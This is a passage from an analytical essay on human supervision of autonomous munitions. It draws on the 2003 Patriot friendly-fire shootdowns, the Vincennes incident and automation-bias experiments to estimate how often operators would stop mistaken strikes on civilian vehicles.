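Even when the link works, the operator has to notice that the munition has selected a civilian truck and then stop the attack. Air-defence crews have done similar work for decades, and armed forces have investigated some of the crews' failures in detail. Two of the best-documented failures occurred during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew.

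Patriot can run in either semi-automatic mode, where an operator must authorise each launch, or automatic mode, where the system fires unless an operator halts it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Hawley, a US Army psychologist, worked on the system for more than 35 years and led the Army's study of what Patriot crews had done wrong. A crew supervising Patriot in automatic mode has much the same job as the operator of a munition circling over a road.

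### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent a coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired on the Tornado.

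The battery crew had a minute, much longer than the seven or eight seconds the controller had at Grdelica. They mainly lacked information and a reason to doubt the symbol. The computer classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its criteria were very broad, based on missile types from all over the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder should have answered the query, but it had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew had a poor picture of the traffic around them. They had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used.

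The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms. The British board of inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the aircraft had really been a missile. American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The operator of a distant munition is not under this pressure, because hesitating over a vehicle that turns out to be a troop carrier loses the army a target but does not endanger the operator.

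### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but had the batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher to ready. On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, destroying a US Navy F/A-18 and killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

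The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different account, based on a summary by US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war. According to the summary, two batteries and a command centre mistook the jet for a missile, and the command centre ordered the launch. Hawley thinks that radar interference created a false track, and that when the interceptor switched on its own seeker and found no missile, it homed in on the jet, which happened to be nearby. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, though the summary did not explain how.

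Both versions give little reason to hope that more supervisors will mean fewer mistakes. In CENTCOM's version, the reports from the two batteries made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real, although no one had checked it against a different kind of evidence. In Hawley's, the second look set off the launch, because the officer did not know or remember what the order would do.

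The officer may have had one more chance to stop the attack, since a Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight. An Army board thought the officer had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considered this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. CENTCOM's spokeswoman later said the case warranted no disciplinary action.

### Rare errors and frequent false alarms

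The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, said Patriot was poorly matched to this war. The Army had designed the system's largely automatic procedures for heavy missile attacks, but in thirty days Patriot engaged only nine real ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

Those figures help explain how a crew could wrongly trust a seemingly reliable system. Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. But Patriot engaged only eleven targets, nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so about 18% of its engagements were mistakes. When the sky is full of friendly aircraft, even a system that almost never mistakes an aircraft for a missile can raise a substantial share of false alarms. A crew told only that such mistakes are rare may wrongly conclude that an alarm is almost certainly genuine.

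On the road, the share of selections that are mistaken also depends on the amount of civilian traffic. Suppose 1,000 civilian vehicles and ten troop carriers pass under the munition, and its software recognises every carrier but also mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a carrier. It will select eleven vehicles, one of which (9%) will be civilian. If refugees double the civilian traffic, two selections in twelve will be mistaken, even though the software's error rate has not changed. An operator therefore needs to know how much civilian traffic there is, and should trust the software's selections less when there is more of it.

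### What the Army changed

The board responded to the failure of supervision by recommending that operators be given more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also wanted better identification equipment and safe return corridors for aircraft, neither of which depends on an alert operator.

The immediate response to the second shootdown was cruder. Hawley reports that the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. A ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask, so in Hawley's view this made Patriot unusable. Patriot did not launch again in that campaign, so it shot down no more friendly aircraft. Luckily no more ballistic missiles came either, since supervision that prevents mistakes by preventing every launch is of little use to an army.

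The Army has since corrected some of the 2003 failings. It accepted that the system can be wrong, added oversight of decisions to fire, and taught crews to question how the computer had classified a target. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was hardly any longer and that operators still changed jobs before they became really proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script. The changes may have helped, but no before-and-after error rates have been published to show how much.

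### People who make the mistake themselves

In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The crew may not deserve all the blame, since *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) uses the incident as a case where flawed software development and procurement contributed to an accident. Even when a system's information is correct, it can be displayed in a way that people under attack will misread.

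The Vincennes incident is the most relevant of these to civilian harm because the victims were civilians, and it counts against the simple view that people correct machines. It does not show that a person who can only stop an attack makes matters worse, because the Vincennes crew could also start an attack and did so.

Mistaken attacks have continued. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, whose strike group was under attack from Yemen, shot down an American jet that had been misidentified as an anti-ship cruise missile (The War Zone, *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*). Task & Purpose reported that Navy investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and thought that people at several levels could have prevented it. In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15s during an Iranian attack. All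 six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) gave no cause, so the incident is not yet evidence for or against supervision.

### Experiments on trusting a machine's advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment that asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether pictures of aircraft showed friends or enemies. Participants had seven or ten seconds for each of ten pictures, some partly hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an algorithm, that was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer.

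Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. Those who knew a little about AI were the most easily swayed, with an estimated 25% chance of changing an answer after an algorithm's advice, compared with 20% for those with the least background in AI and 16% for those with the most. This suggests that a short introductory course might make operators more trusting without improving their judgment.

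However, participants who changed their answers did not necessarily make mistakes. In the practice rounds, participants got an average of 2.65 pictures out of five right, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing gives up little accuracy by taking advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who follows a machine's advice than of how often a competent operator would let it strike the wrong target.

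In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. The comparison covered only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on an algorithm's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and background in AI.

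This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that training caused the difference. The cadets had volunteered, they were already better at the task when practicing it (77% correct, against 52% for the public), and they took the survey three years after the public did. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the cause. West Point cadets are also future officers, not experienced weapon operators.

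They also report that both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials, and treat this as a sign of aversion to algorithms. The figure probably overstates distrust, because it seems to include trials in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and an algorithm's advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials in total, close to the 516 in the analysis.

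Radiologists did much worse when given wrong suggestions in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

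One likely reason for the difference is that the radiologists had learned to trust the system, whereas the cadets received advice that was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The operator over the road is therefore at risk of automation bias, because if 96% of the munition's selections are correct, the operator will usually see many correct ones before the first mistake.

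The cadets also had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a supervisor normally sees the machine's choice first, perhaps as a box around a truck with the words "troop carrier". An army could copy the experiment by asking the operator to classify the vehicle before the label appears, if the munition pauses long enough. Kahn and colleagues did not test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no warning, and a supervisor with a veto is especially likely to fail by doing nothing.

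### Long watches and several screens

After the 2003 shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that nobody can expect this of them. People who monitor a system for long periods while nothing happens struggle to stay alert and are slow to understand what is happening when something does.

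Software that points out possible targets does not necessarily prevent mistakes by tired supervisors. In an experiment on detecting undersea threats, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, such cues did not improve detection or classification at times of day when participants were alert. Detection with the cues did not get worse with fatigue, but tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. A tired supervisor could therefore confidently stop a legitimate strike, so an army should not rely on tired operators to report when their judgment is failing.

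An operator who watches a munition over a road for 40 minutes has a shorter task than one who spends a day at a Patriot console, and has traffic to look at. But the cadets finished their survey in a median of 12 minutes, so their results provide little evidence of how an operator would perform in the fourth hour of a shift, after watching five munitions one after another.

It is harder to assess whether supervisors can prevent mistaken attacks when they watch several munitions at once, because experiments with several vehicles often test other skills. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, 73 Australian undergraduates completed 150 simulated missions, choosing each time which of two uncrewed vehicles should search an area. This tested whether they could plan with the help of automation, not whether they would notice that one of four munitions was about to hit the wrong vehicle.

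A hypothetical calculation shows why the number of video feeds per operator matters. Suppose the mattresses on a truck are visible for 20 seconds, the operator needs five uninterrupted seconds to recognise them, and the operator looks at each feed for ten seconds in turn. With two feeds, the operator always gets a long enough look. The chance of getting one falls to 50% with four feeds and 25% with eight. An alert that brought up the right feed before each strike would raise these chances, provided two alerts did not arrive together.

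*Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* raises a similar worry about fighter pilots who supervise drones. If a drone rapidly offers a busy pilot a list of targets, the pilot may not notice that one of them is a civilian aircraft the software listed by mistake. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it fits what happened to the radiologists, and pilots must also fly their own aircraft while they check the targets.

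### The objection that supervisors are useless or harmful

Hawley observed that developers and users of air-defence systems often claimed to have "positive human control" when they had little more than "a warm body" at the console. In Hawley's view, a system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. If so, a commander who assigns an untrained operator to the munition provides only nominal supervision.

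Critics can also argue that the operator will make things worse. The earlier hypothetical calculation, in which civilians made up 4% of the munition's targets, gives them some support. In ten engagements, the operator would stop on average about 0.19 mistaken strikes and 0.38 valid ones. Two out of three interventions would therefore be wrong, even though the operator would roughly halve the expected civilian deaths. A commander who reviews the interventions one by one may decide that the operator is incompetent, and an operator who is criticised for most of them may stop intervening.

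That would be a mistake if wrongly sparing a carrier merely delays the attack, since the two kinds of error have very different consequences. Wrongly sparing a target is a more serious problem in air defence, where the missile may kill the people the system protects. Hawley accepted that operators who supervise too closely can be overwhelmed in a large missile attack, and that a high level of automation is then clearly necessary.

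The objection that operators approve wrong strikes is weaker where they have only a veto, since a veto cannot add a strike. But the veto must work as the operator expects. The officer whose order destroyed the F/A-18 had lifted a block on firing without intending to fire. Similarly, an operator might release a paused munition to get a better view and find that it attacks at once. Separate controls for "keep looking" and "permit attack" would make this less likely. Designers should also be wary of letting operators override a software decision not to strike, since that would allow a mistake like the one on the Vincennes.

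Supporters of supervision reply that armies can improve it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recommend better training, design and procedures after studying accidents in cars, airliners and air defence. Hawley wanted users to accept that a system is fallible, crews to practise on difficult cases until they become experts, and developers to test how people work with a weapon while there is still time to redesign it. For the munition, that might mean drilling operators on trucks that the software has mistaken for carriers, and limiting how long they are on watch and how many feeds they monitor.

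This reply is plausible, but such measures are harder to maintain in wartime than to recommend. The Army received Hawley's warnings about Patriot in 1992 and did not act on them before 2003. Experience also reduced the radiologists' errors but did not eliminate them. A commander should plan around the training that operators actually have.

### From lost aircraft to civilians on a road

The Patriot cases show that a trained crew with a minute to think can fail to stop a mistaken attack. Because successful interventions rarely appear in the public record, these cases cannot show how often supervision fails.

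Incidents involving friendly aircraft are also weak evidence about attacks on civilian trucks. Friendly aircraft carry transponders, follow published routes and belong to forces that want them to return safely. The families on the road have none of these protections, which suggests that mistakes about them could be more common and less likely to come to light. On the other hand, the munition's operator should have an easier job than the Patriot crews, because the operator sees video and is in no immediate danger, while the crews saw a symbol on a radar display and believed that they might be about to die.

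Laboratory tasks can measure error rates, but nobody dies in them, the participants are usually students, and the advice is wrong far more often than most armies would tolerate. Adding civilians to the task does not make it realistic. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, 135 students flew simulated drones over places that held either enemies or civilians, and saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each. They had much less basis for disagreeing with the software than an operator who can follow a truck for two minutes.

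The result depends heavily on how often operators catch mistakes. The table uses the earlier example, in which 1.2 civilians would die without supervision and the link works 80% of the time. It includes the radiologists' scores only to show how much the result varies, because reading a mammogram is a different task from identifying a truck.

| Share of mistakes the operator notices and stops | Basis for the figure | Expected civilian deaths |
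|---|---|---|
| 82.3% | Very experienced radiologists given correct suggestions | 0.41 |
| 60% | Assumption in the earlier example | 0.62 |
| 45.5% | Very experienced radiologists given wrong suggestions | 0.76 |
| 19.8% | Inexperienced radiologists given wrong suggestions | 1.01 |

Even the worst of these operators saves some lives, but a commander might reasonably find a better use for that crew. To decide, the commander needs to know what share of mistaken attacks these operators stop when they use this display, at the end of a normal watch, with as many munitions as they will supervise in practice. The commander also needs the rate of wrongly stopped strikes, because it determines how much supervision reduces military effectiveness.

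An army could measure both by inserting recordings of vehicles into training flights without telling the operators. The civilian vehicles should be ones that the software misidentifies. If operators practise only on family cars that nobody could confuse with a troop carrier, they will score well but still fail to recognise a civilian truck that fools both them and the software. The recordings should also be rare enough that operators do not expect one every few minutes.

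Even a small test of this kind can show that operators stop some mistaken strikes. If they stop 12 of 20, the true rate is probably 36–81% (a 95% confidence interval). That range is too wide to predict the number of deaths. If they stop 120 of 200, it narrows to 53–67%.

A commander without test results can still ask what the operator will see. If the screen shows only the software's label and a moving dot, the operator has almost no independent reason to object, like the Patriot crew with its missile symbol. The operator would have a much better chance of preventing a mistaken attack with a clear picture of the truck, a report that refugees have left the town, and permission to stop a strike without asking first.
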